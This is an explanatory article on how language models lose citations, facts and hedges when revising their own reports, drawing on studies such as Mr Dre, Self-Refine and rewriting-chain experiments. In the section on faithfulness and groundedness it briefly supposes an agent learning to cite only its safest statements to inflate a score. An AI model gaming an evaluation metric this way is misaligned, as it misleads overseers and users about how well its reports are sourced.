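# Factual degradation when language models revise their own long-form output

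## What a revision can do to a report's claims and sources

When a language model revises its own factual report, the new version can read better than the original but have weaker evidence for its claims. The model may remove citations from existing claims, add new claims without sources, or delete correct passages. Researchers study this degradation by having a model write a report and revise it, then scoring both versions.

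Much of the recent work concerns research agents, often called deep research agents, which are systems of one or more language models that search the web and write long, cited reports. OpenAI and Perplexity both offer one. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such agents named Mr Dre. In its notation, an agent A receives a question q and writes a first report, r₁ = A(q). Someone responds with feedback f₁, and the agent returns a second report, r₂ = A(q, r₁, f₁). The third report depends on the question, both earlier reports and both rounds of feedback, and later reports follow the same pattern.

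Each round after the first draft is a revision pass. The papers use the term "turn" instead and count the draft as turn 1. Self-revision means that a model rewrites its own text, with or without someone else's comments. A self-reflection is a pass in which the model gets no comments, only an instruction to reflect on its text and revise it. In Mr Dre, the whole instruction is "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

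A revision pass returns a complete report rather than a list of changes. In a full rewrite, the model generates the entire document again, so a sentence, figure or web address survives only if the model writes it out a second time. A local edit changes only named passages, which avoids this risk for the rest of the text.

### How a report loses support

Even a request about style can change what a report claims. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a simulated user asked only for varied sentence length in a report on the software company Palantir. The agent wrote shorter sentences, but it also dropped material, including the statement that Palantir's early revenue came mostly from government contracts. Chen and colleagues present this as an example of missing content, but comparing the two passages shows that the agent also added a claim that Palantir's software links financial records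 and travel logs. The printed text shows no source for that claim.

A revision can also remove citations while keeping the subject matter. In another printed case, the first version of a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek listed 34 sources and had numbered markers in the text. The user wanted more about one model's performance on creative tasks. The revised version listed 20 sources and had no markers. A reader could still open the listed sources but could no longer tell which ones supported which sentence.

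A citation that stays in place but no longer supports its claim is harder to spot. This can happen when the model rewords a claim beyond what its source contains, or moves a link to a neighbouring sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a reader can trace a claim to a source and whether that source supports it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write cited answers, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. For the eleven frontier models, links opened more than 94% of the time and pages were on topic more than 80% of the time, but pages supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Since a draft often contains many unsupported citations before it is revised,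 an evaluator has to compare the two versions to tell which ones the revision introduced.

A revision can turn "may reduce" into "reduces", which makes the report's claim stronger than its source supports. It can also make a claim weaker than the source warrants. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* that recent GPT versions added qualifications the material did not support when asked to make paragraphs hold up under peer review.

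Some of these losses arise inside a research agent before a user sees any draft, because its components pass text to one another and rewrite it on the way. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They took sentences from three open-source systems and checked each against the inputs that the component writing it had received. Their labels distinguish four mistakes:

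- hallucination, where the input does not fully support the sentence;
- reliance on uncited input, where the sentence is faithful to its input but the input had no source;
- uncited output, where the input had a source and the sentence has none;
- insufficient citations, where the sentence keeps some of the necessary sources and loses others.

The same labels would fit a revision pass, with the earlier draft as one of the inputs. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the component that assembles and edits it. Most of those were citation mistakes, and roughly 31% were hallucinations, meaning text the input did not support. These shares are rough, because the automatic labels matched human ones for only 76% of the 50 sentences in the validation sample.

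### Counting supported claims

Measuring these changes requires a unit smaller than a sentence, because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims. For example, a source might confirm only the founding date in the invented sentence "The company, founded in 2003, has 4,000 employees and operates in 30 countries." In *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. *FACTSCORE* therefore breaks text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen source supports. For the biographies, that source was Wikipedia.

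This works well for biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable statements, but less well for texts that also contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its extractor also uses the surrounding sentences, so that "he won it twice" becomes a claim that names the person and the prize. It then searches Google for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten search results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses these three stages of extraction, retrieval and verification, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

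Chen and colleagues adapted VeriScore to cited reports by replacing the open search with the report's own citations. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. A program splits the report at blank lines. For each piece, GPT-4.1-mini lists the atomic claims together with any web addresses cited for them.
2. A second program fetches the cited pages, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, condenses each page to about a fifth of its length while trying to keep whatever bears on the claims.
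3. An LLM judge, meaning a language model used to score text, compares each claim with the condensed pages. It labels the claim "supported", "contradictory" or "insufficient".

Errors can enter at every step. The condensed page may omit the sentence needed to judge the claim. A dead link is labeled "insufficient" even if the page was sound when the agent read it. The extractor may split a reworded passage into more claims than it found in the original, which changes the totals even though the content is the same. Chen and colleagues had people check 60 decisions by the judge that scores a report's content, with 95.8% agreement, but they report no such check for the judge that scores support. The task can be difficult for people too. When Song and colleagues gave three annotators 50 claims and their search results, all three agreed on 82% of the claims.

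Evaluators also differ in what they count. Onweller and colleagues let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it. Hirsch and colleagues discard sentences that need no citation, whereas Mr Dre includes every verifiable claim in the total. Reports that score 60% on one test and 50% on another may therefore be equally good. It is safer to compare a draft's score with its revision's, using the same procedure for both.

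### Unsupported is not the same as false

A claim that fails the support check may well be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes a model that summarised an article about a London mayoral election and correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not mention. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the summary content that a reader could not infer from the source was factual.

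In the human labels behind VeriScore, search results supported 176 of 320 claims (55%) and contradicted only 9. The results were inconclusive for the other 135 (about 42%), some because the claim was too vague to check and others because no result addressed some part of it. The search results therefore contradicted one in sixteen of the 144 claims they didn't support. That ratio doesn't necessarily hold for other material. Min and colleagues looked at 30 facts from the search engine Perplexity that Wikipedia did not support, and for 13 of them, a sentence on Wikipedia directly contradicted the fact.

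A claim can also be false even though its source supports it, because the source can be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose prose credited a director with various debut awards for the film *Kick*, while its table correctly listed one. A report that repeated the prose and linked to the article would have a source for a false claim. For this reason, they define a supported fact relative to a source that the user trusts and do not claim to measure truth in general. The same caution applies to Onweller and colleagues' "Fact Check", which tests whether the cited page backs the claim.

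To get closer to truth, an evaluator has to look beyond a report's citations. For claims that could affect its verdict on a report, the system in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first checks the cited URLs and then, if needed, runs a limited search for other evidence. Mr Dre does not search beyond the citations, so a fall in its scores after a revision means that the report's own citations support less of what it claims, but does not show whether more of the report is false.

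### Two ratios, and how a revision moves them

Mr Dre condenses the labels into two numbers. Let E be the set of all claims extracted from a report, E_cited the claims with at least one citation, and S the claims that a cited page supports. Then

citation faithfulness = |S| / |E_cited|

claim groundedness = |S| / |E|

Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the cited pages support. Groundedness is the share of all claims, cited or not, that a cited page supports. An uncited claim can't count as supported because the judge has no page to compare it with, so even a well-known fact lowers groundedness if it has no citation. Groundedness equals faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that have a citation.

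Suppose a report makes 20 claims, 12 of which have citations, and the cited pages support 9 of those 12. Faithfulness is 9/12, or 75%, and groundedness is 9/20, or 45%. The table shows three revisions of this report, each starting from the original.

| Revision | All claims | Cited | Supported | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 20 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 45% |
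| Add 5 claims without citations | 25 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 36% |
| Remove the citations from 4 supported claims | 20 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 25% |
| Remove the citations from the 3 unsupported claims | 20 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 45% |

Adding five unsourced claims doesn't change the faithfulness score, because faithfulness ignores uncited claims. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the revision had done no harm. Groundedness falls, because the unsourced claims dilute the sourced ones.

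When four supported claims lose their citations, both numbers fall, and groundedness falls more, from 45% to 25%. This can happen without any change to the report's wording. The four claims are as true as before, but the reader can no longer use the citations to check them.

Removing the links from the three claims that their sources did not support raises faithfulness to 100%. The edit is defensible because the links were misleading, but the claims remain in the report with no better support than before. An agent that learned to cite only its safest statements would get the same score while leaving the rest of its text without sources. Groundedness is 45% both before and after the edit, so it does not reward removing the links, but it also does not reflect that the misleading links are gone.

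Neither number is enough on its own, and even together they don't detect deletions. A revision that kept one supported claim and deleted the other 19 would score 100% on both. An evaluator therefore also needs the raw counts of claims and citations, and some measure of content. Mr Dre uses coverage, the weighted share of a question's required content that the report contains, and the break rate, the share of previously covered criteria whose score falls after a revision.

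## Self-Refine and the first tests of unaided self-correction

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, without extra training or human feedback. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Several later studies reran the method and got weaker results.

Self-Refine needs three prompts. The first asks a model M for a draft, y₀, of a task x. The second asks the same model for feedback on the draft. The third gives the model the task, the draft and the feedback, and asks for a new version. In round t:

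fb_t = M(x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t)

When the model rewrites, it sees every earlier version and comment. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. In the experiments, it ran for at most four rounds.

The prompts include worked examples, which steer the model toward feedback that identifies a specific phrase and proposes a concrete change. In one printed example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and the model drafts a bland reply about socialising and staying active. The model then criticises the reply for containing no information about the game, and rewrites it to mention quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination and to ask whether the user has played before.

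### What the 20 points measured

The table shows the results for GPT-4, one of three main models in the study.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 | 49.2 |
| Reversing the opinion in a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 | 32.4 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | Share of concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
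| Making code readable | Share of well-named variables, according to GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 | 28.8 |
| Inventing an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 | 25.6 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 |
| Maths word problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 | 0.2 |

These gains average 25 points. The same calculation gives 18 points for ChatGPT and 14 for GPT-3.5.

For the preference tasks, Madaan and colleagues compared pairs of outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced each, and picked the one that better followed the instruction. They also used GPT-4 as a judge and reported a correlation of 68% to 82% with the human choices. The two dialogue scores add up to 100 for every model, so they appear to be the two sides of one comparison. If so, winning about three comparisons in four counts as a gain of about 49 points. The average gain of 20 combines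 such margins with changes in the share of problems solved, so it is hard to interpret.

In Self-Refine, the largest gains were mostly on tasks judged by preference, and there was almost no gain on maths problems. GPT-4 had little room to improve on maths, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1% and didn't improve either. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside signal identified the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points and ChatGPT gained 1.4.

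None of the seven tasks involved a long report with citations. Judges comparing versions of a dialogue reply had no sources to check, and none of the scores measured whether a rewrite kept each claim with its evidence.

### Accuracy before and after correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, where the model gets no outside information about its answer. The model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers again with the review in its context. In one successful case, GPT-3.5 calculated the cost of gift bags for a party. It first answered $18 because it had allowed for absent guests twice. It found the mistake in its review and then gave the correct answer, $24.

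The model made such repairs less often than it changed right answers to wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers ("oracle labels") to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one correction | After two | With oracle labels |
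|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The oracle column explains why some earlier papers had reported success. A loop that checks each answer against the correct one and stops at the first match can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question even a random second guess would improve the expected score. This setup has limited practical use, because someone who already has the correct answers has little need for the model.

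Some of the drops are small. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 200 questions per test, so its two-point drop on everyday knowledge amounts to four questions. GPT-3.5's much larger drop on that test is stronger evidence, because they ran it on all 1,221 questions. They suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it toward one of them.

The wording of the request also affected the results. For the maths problems, the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings that were more neutral on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. With all three, its maths accuracy fell after one correction, from 62% to between 43.5% and 58% depending on the wording.

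Huang and colleagues also found a problem with the Self-Refine task that requires a text to include a set of concepts. The original first prompt didn't clearly state that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When they added that requirement to the first prompt, a single draft included 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after refinement. Applying the Self-Refine prompts to these drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. At least on this task, much of the original gain came from feedback that supplied a requirement the first prompt should have stated clearly.

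### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed correction can mean the model didn't notice the mistake, or noticed it but couldn't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and labelled the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped one at the fourth step. Human annotators labelled four of the five kinds, and they agreed almost perfectly.

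The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. When the researchers asked about each step separately, models reported mistakes more often in solutions that had none, probably because each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, Tyen and colleagues told it where the mistake was. The model kept all the steps before it, generated a different version of the wrong step, and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, while restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. Knowing the location helped, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" in the paper's title overstates the result.

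The procedure also spoiled up to 11% of the answers that had been right, which means that its value depends on the quality of the draft. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, g the share of wrong answers that a revision repairs, and l the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − l) + (1 − a)g

On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, revision corrected 43.9% of wrong answers (g) and made 6.7% of right answers wrong (l). Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, revision would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of g/(g + l), or about 87%. That figure is uncertain because l comes from only 45 answers, but in any revision, a more accurate draft has more correct content to lose.

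Madaan and colleagues examined 35 of Self-Refine's failures on code and maths. Only 6% occurred because the model carried out good feedback badly. In 33%, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. A model can therefore find the right passage and still misdiagnose what is wrong with it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate errors in students' work even when they can see the reference solution.

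### When a longer output gets a better score

To improve its own work, a model should at least be able to tell its better answers from its worse ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-[In]Correct* by having models generate several answers to the same question and then choose the best. They compared the chosen answer's score with that of an answer picked at random. The questions covered maths, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

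In 54 of 56 tests, choosing gave no statistically significant advantage. The smallest Llama-2 model did worse than chance on general knowledge, scoring 20.2% with its chosen answers and 37.1% with random ones. But the strongest models showed small gains on nearly every task, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no advantage. The choice was also difficult by design, because the candidates were all answers that the model was likely to generate. The models chose better when Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with more obviously wrong ones.

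Jiang and colleagues then reran several Self-Refine tasks. On the task with required concepts, the model often extended its previous sentences and ignored the feedback, yet its score kept rising with each round. On the code task, it made variable names longer and more descriptive. When asked to compare successive versions, the models preferred the newer one in only 46.5% to 58.7% of cases, depending on the task. These results make it harder to credit the gains to good self-criticism, but they don't show whether models favour their own text or write toward the score.

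In a cited report, growth of this kind could raise a score for content while lowering claim groundedness.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are now old, and many current models reason at length before they answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested self-correction again with 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 1,000 problems range from maths to law essays and humanities questions. Each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. The models could revise each answer up to four times.

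Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. Unaided revision helped somewhat more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5. When the researchers told the models which items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%. With feedback on only half of the items, models fixed most of those and few of the rest.

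In another condition, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist after its first answer, without saying which items it had missed, and it reached 75.8%. They conclude that models can refine their answers but don't identify what to fix. Huang and colleagues' objection to Self-Refine applies here too, since the model saw the criteria only after drafting. Part of the gain may come from a clearer statement of the task, and giving the model the checklist before its first draft would show how much.

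A pass mark that requires every item to be correct can also hide damage, because an answer that has already failed on one item can get others wrong without changing the pass rate. Between the second and third versions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 19.1% of the tracked results changed from correct to incorrect and 8.1% changed the other way, but the pass rate barely moved, from 8.5% to 8.6%.

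Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, reran Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and competition maths. After one round, mean accuracy fell from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o. The worst case was Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers to make 24. On that task, DeepSeek-R1 corrected about 5% of its answers and changed about 38% from right to wrong.

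Rahmani and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the task between versions instead of criticising its answer. The model writes a template that lists the variables, rules and expected format, then solves the problem again. Mean accuracy rose for all four models, by 3 to 24 points. These tasks have explicit rules that a template can capture, and it is unclear how well the approach would transfer to open-ended writing.

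*SciΠvot* (October 2026) tests models' judgment at turning points in research projects. Five models reviewed their own answers twice. They were not told whether their answers were right, but they could read more of the project's files. The first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, while the second corrected 264 and introduced 305. Mean accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second.

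Telling a model that its answer is wrong can do more harm than making a neutral request. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It appears to have treated the comment as an instruction to change the answer. Asking a model to improve a sound report may trigger the same reaction.

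### From short answers to cited reports

The self-reflection instruction in Mr Dre asks the agent only to reflect and revise, which gives the model even less guidance than Self-Refine did. To test the value of feedback, Madaan and colleagues made it generic or removed it. On the task of reversing a review's opinion, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Specific feedback also gave the best results for code and acronyms, though the differences were much smaller. A bare request for reflection is therefore probably a weak way to repair a report, and the break-even calculation suggests that reports with mostly sound citations could lose the most from it.

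Checking a citation also differs from checking a sum, because a model can redo the arithmetic from the question alone but needs the relevant text to tell whether a page supports a sentence. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that self-criticism can't identify information the model lacks. Failures on maths therefore don't predict what happens when an agent reopens its sources while revising.

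The distinction between finding and fixing mistakes also doesn't cover the loss of material that the model never judged to be wrong. Tyen and colleagues kept every step before the mistake unchanged, but a full rewrite can drop a citation from any part of a report. Tests that score only a final answer can't detect this, because the answer counts as preserved if the gift bags still cost $24 after a rewrite.

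## Facts and certainty in repeated rewriting

When a model rewrites its own rewrite, every small change becomes part of the next input. Several studies isolate this effect with a rewriting chain, modelled on the children's game of telephone. A model M receives a text, rewrites it under a fixed instruction C, and then receives only the new version:

s_{t+1} = M(s_t, C)

Self-Refine kept every earlier version and comment in the model's input, but a chain keeps only the latest text. The model in a chain also has no sources to consult, so if one step drops a figure, a later step can restore it only by guessing. Research agents revising a cited report can reopen their sources, so a chain is a harsher test. A chain also repeats a single task, whereas DELEGATE-52 tests long editing sessions with varied tasks.

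Most of the scores in these studies measure how much of the original text a rewrite preserves, not whether the rewrite's claims are true.

### One sentence through a hundred translations

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. They print several versions of one news sentence that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, translated into Thai and back. The table paraphrases these versions.

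| Round | What happens | What the money is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slabs fall off a lorry on a bend and write off a passing car; the driver gets a fine | The car's value, £50,000 |
| 2 | A stone slab falls off a lorry at a bend and damages a passing car; the driver gets a fine | The car's value, "up to £50,000" |
| 10 | A large rock comes off a bus at a bend and forces passing cars off the road | A $50,000 fine for the bus |
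| 50 | A large rock hits a bus that is changing lanes and causes an explosion | $50,000 in compensation for the bus |
| 100 | A large rock collides with a small car and causes an explosion | $50,000 in compensation for the car |

The changes in the first two rounds are small. The text describes the car as damaged instead of written off, and gives its value as an upper limit. By round 10, it describes the sum as the fine and gives it in dollars instead of pounds. By round 50, it describes the vehicle that caused the accident as the victim. The number 50,000 remains through all 100 rounds, so a program that only searched for that number would detect no loss.

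For the main experiment, Mohamed and colleagues took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024. They used Llama and Mistral-7B, another small open model, and scored each version with Min and colleagues' FActScore method, using the original text as the trusted source. The score therefore falls when a rewrite changes or invents a fact, but not when it leaves one out.

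The loss depended heavily on the language. On the news texts, Llama's score had an average slope of −0.004 with French and −0.018 with Thai, while Mistral's slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes are useful only for ranking the chains, because a score between 0 and 1 can't fall by 0.038 a hundred times.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether more complex chains lose facts faster. They mixed several languages and models and picked a model at random for each translation.

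| Chain | Translations per round | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and Thai, two models | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French and Thai, three models | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese and German, two models | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

After ten rounds, the original supported less than 8% of the facts in any of these chains. The chain with four languages did worst, but it had gone through 50 translations and the others only 30. Adding a third model slightly slowed the loss, possibly because that model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, was a little larger. Mistral alone with Thai had the same average slope as the four-language chain. The evidence that complexity itself speeds up the loss is therefore weak, and one poor combination of model and language can lose facts just as quickly.

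The effect also occurs without translation. When the researchers asked the models to rephrase 30 English news articles while preserving all the meaning, the factual score declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by step 100. Rephrasing is closer to self-revision than translation is, although models of this size are much weaker than those in current research agents.

A lower temperature preserved more facts. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely one. In a test of Llama with French, the factual score at the lowest setting dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. One of the articles reported that UEFA had fined the English and Irish football associations after crowds booed the national anthems. At the lowest setting, the text still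 included these details after 100 rounds, but at a temperature of 1 it mentioned only sanctions for "incidents" before the match.

### Which facts survive when a text gets shorter

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes another chain, and a score that ignores omissions would miss much of what happened in it. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about a city council's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, sums, quotations and hedges. In each of 100 runs, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, passed the article along for 100 steps.

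On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) remained at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed around nine. The city's name survived in every run, and sums of money and other quantities usually did too. About 35% of the dates and 30% of the vote counts survived. Quotations, hedges, percentages and attributed claims mostly vanished, half of them within one to three steps.

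The instruction explains part of this result, because it told the model to "share the important parts of this information", not all of it. The final text had about 50 words, roughly a quarter of the original length. Its marked details were slightly denser, with one for every six words compared with one for every seven or eight in the original. The experiment shows which details a model drops when it shortens a text, but it doesn't show that a rewrite of the same length would lose two-thirds of them.

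In a final step, the model was asked to present the text to a human reader. This did not restore the missing details, as the average went only from 8.7 to 8.8. The last version still scored 0.78 for similarity to the original on a standard measure of meaning, which compares numerical representations of two texts. A text can evidently stay close to its original on such a measure after losing most of its details.

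Ghafouri and Ferrara ran a second chain on a text that set out three views on data privacy, each introduced as one that some people hold. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The share of versions acknowledging that every option involves trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. The model also added numbered lists and tended to replace attributed views with an impersonal framework of factors or principles. In a research report, this replacement would remove the information about who holds a view, even if the view survived.

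### How often rewriting changes a claim's certainty

The library article contained only two hedges, so it gives little evidence about how models treat them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested certainty directly. In one of their examples, the radiology sentence "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size." The rewrite removed "appears" and the information that the heart was at the upper end of the normal range.

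Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original x₀ and its rewrite x₁, the change is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

δ is positive when the rewrite is firmer and negative when it is weaker. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

Belem and colleagues have GPT-5.4-mini compare the original with the rewrite instead of computing c directly, because scoring each text separately missed subtle changes. The model isn't told which text is which, and it chooses among five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It does this twice, with the texts in opposite order. If the two answers favour the same text to different degrees, the researchers use the weaker one. If the answers favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

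The researchers compared this judge with 129 people who rated 240 pairs. Agreement among these raters was low (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect). The judge's answers correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average rater, so the judge is a reasonable but noisy substitute for a single rater. In an early test of 100 pairs constructed to express the same certainty, the judge rated the new version firmer in nine cases and weaker in four. Where the measured rate of distortion is low, some of it may therefore be measurement error.

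Five models then rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings, each as a paraphrase and as a sentence in the style of *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports, each as a paraphrase and as a simple version for patients. The table shows how often a single rewrite changed the expressed certainty.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
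|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The high rates for news style partly reflect the genre, in which phrases such as "scientists have discovered" are common. But human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty only 23.9% of the time by the same measure. This isn't a controlled comparison, since journalists had different information and aims. The paraphrases are more relevant to self-revision, because that task gave no reason to make a claim firmer or weaker.

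Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. On science, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both roughly equally often, and on radiology, Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them. Apart from GPT-5.4-nano, the models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. The two groups were the same size, so the difference isn't simply due to hedged claims having more room to be strengthened.

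Removing hedges shortens a text, so some of the added certainty could be a side effect of compression. Shorter outputs were more likely to add certainty, but the news-style rewrites still added more than the paraphrases after Belem and colleagues controlled for length. They also found no meaningful correlation between whether a model otherwise endorsed a claim and whether it strengthened that claim.

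Larger models still often changed the certainty of the text they rewrote. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of the news-style rewrites, compared with 74.8% for the much smaller Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version (46.1% versus 44.3%).

In the test closest to report revision, models both paraphrased and summarised each of 500 whole academic abstracts, and the judge matched the claims in each output to those in the original. Between 15% and 25% of matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The lower overall rate doesn't necessarily mean that certainty changes less often in whole documents, because the procedure differed and the researchers had not checked this version of the judge against human ratings.

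### Temperature and repetition

Lowering the temperature to zero raised certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims firmer. In the translation chains, by contrast, a low temperature preserved facts. One plausible explanation is that the two experiments measured different kinds of error. A lower temperature makes random word substitutions, such as "rock" for "slab", less common. But if the model's most likely wording is firmer than the original, a lower temperature makes the model choose it more often.

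Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase their own output five times and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first step, and the rates then levelled off. For radiology sentences, claims kept getting firmer. Claude Haiku had strengthened 20% of the claims after one step and 40% after five. The share of weakened claims stayed almost flat.

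Radiology sentences contain 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words, about three times the 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference in results, since repeated rewriting can remove a sentence's hedges one at a time, but they did not test it.

*Lost Before Translation* used longer chains and found instead that texts converged on a moderate level of assertiveness. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to extremely assertive. Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote each one over 100 steps, in 100 separate runs. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4. The tentative texts rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones fell by 1.3 to 2.6.

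The assertive texts therefore moved further than the tentative ones, the opposite of what Belem and colleagues found. The difference may come from the material. The most assertive sweetener text called weight loss a "biological certainty" and described doubt as "pure delusion", so toning it down could bring it closer to the evidence. The scientific findings were ordinary sentences from research papers, so they are a better guide to the claims in a cited report. In both experiments, hedged claims tended to become firmer.

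### How readers judged the rewritten texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed people either an original text or the version produced by the chain, with about 200 participants for each kind of text. Readers found the rewritten sweetener texts more credible, with ratings on a seven-point scale rising from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. They also considered the confidence of the rewritten versions more appropriate, although they had learned nothing new about the evidence.

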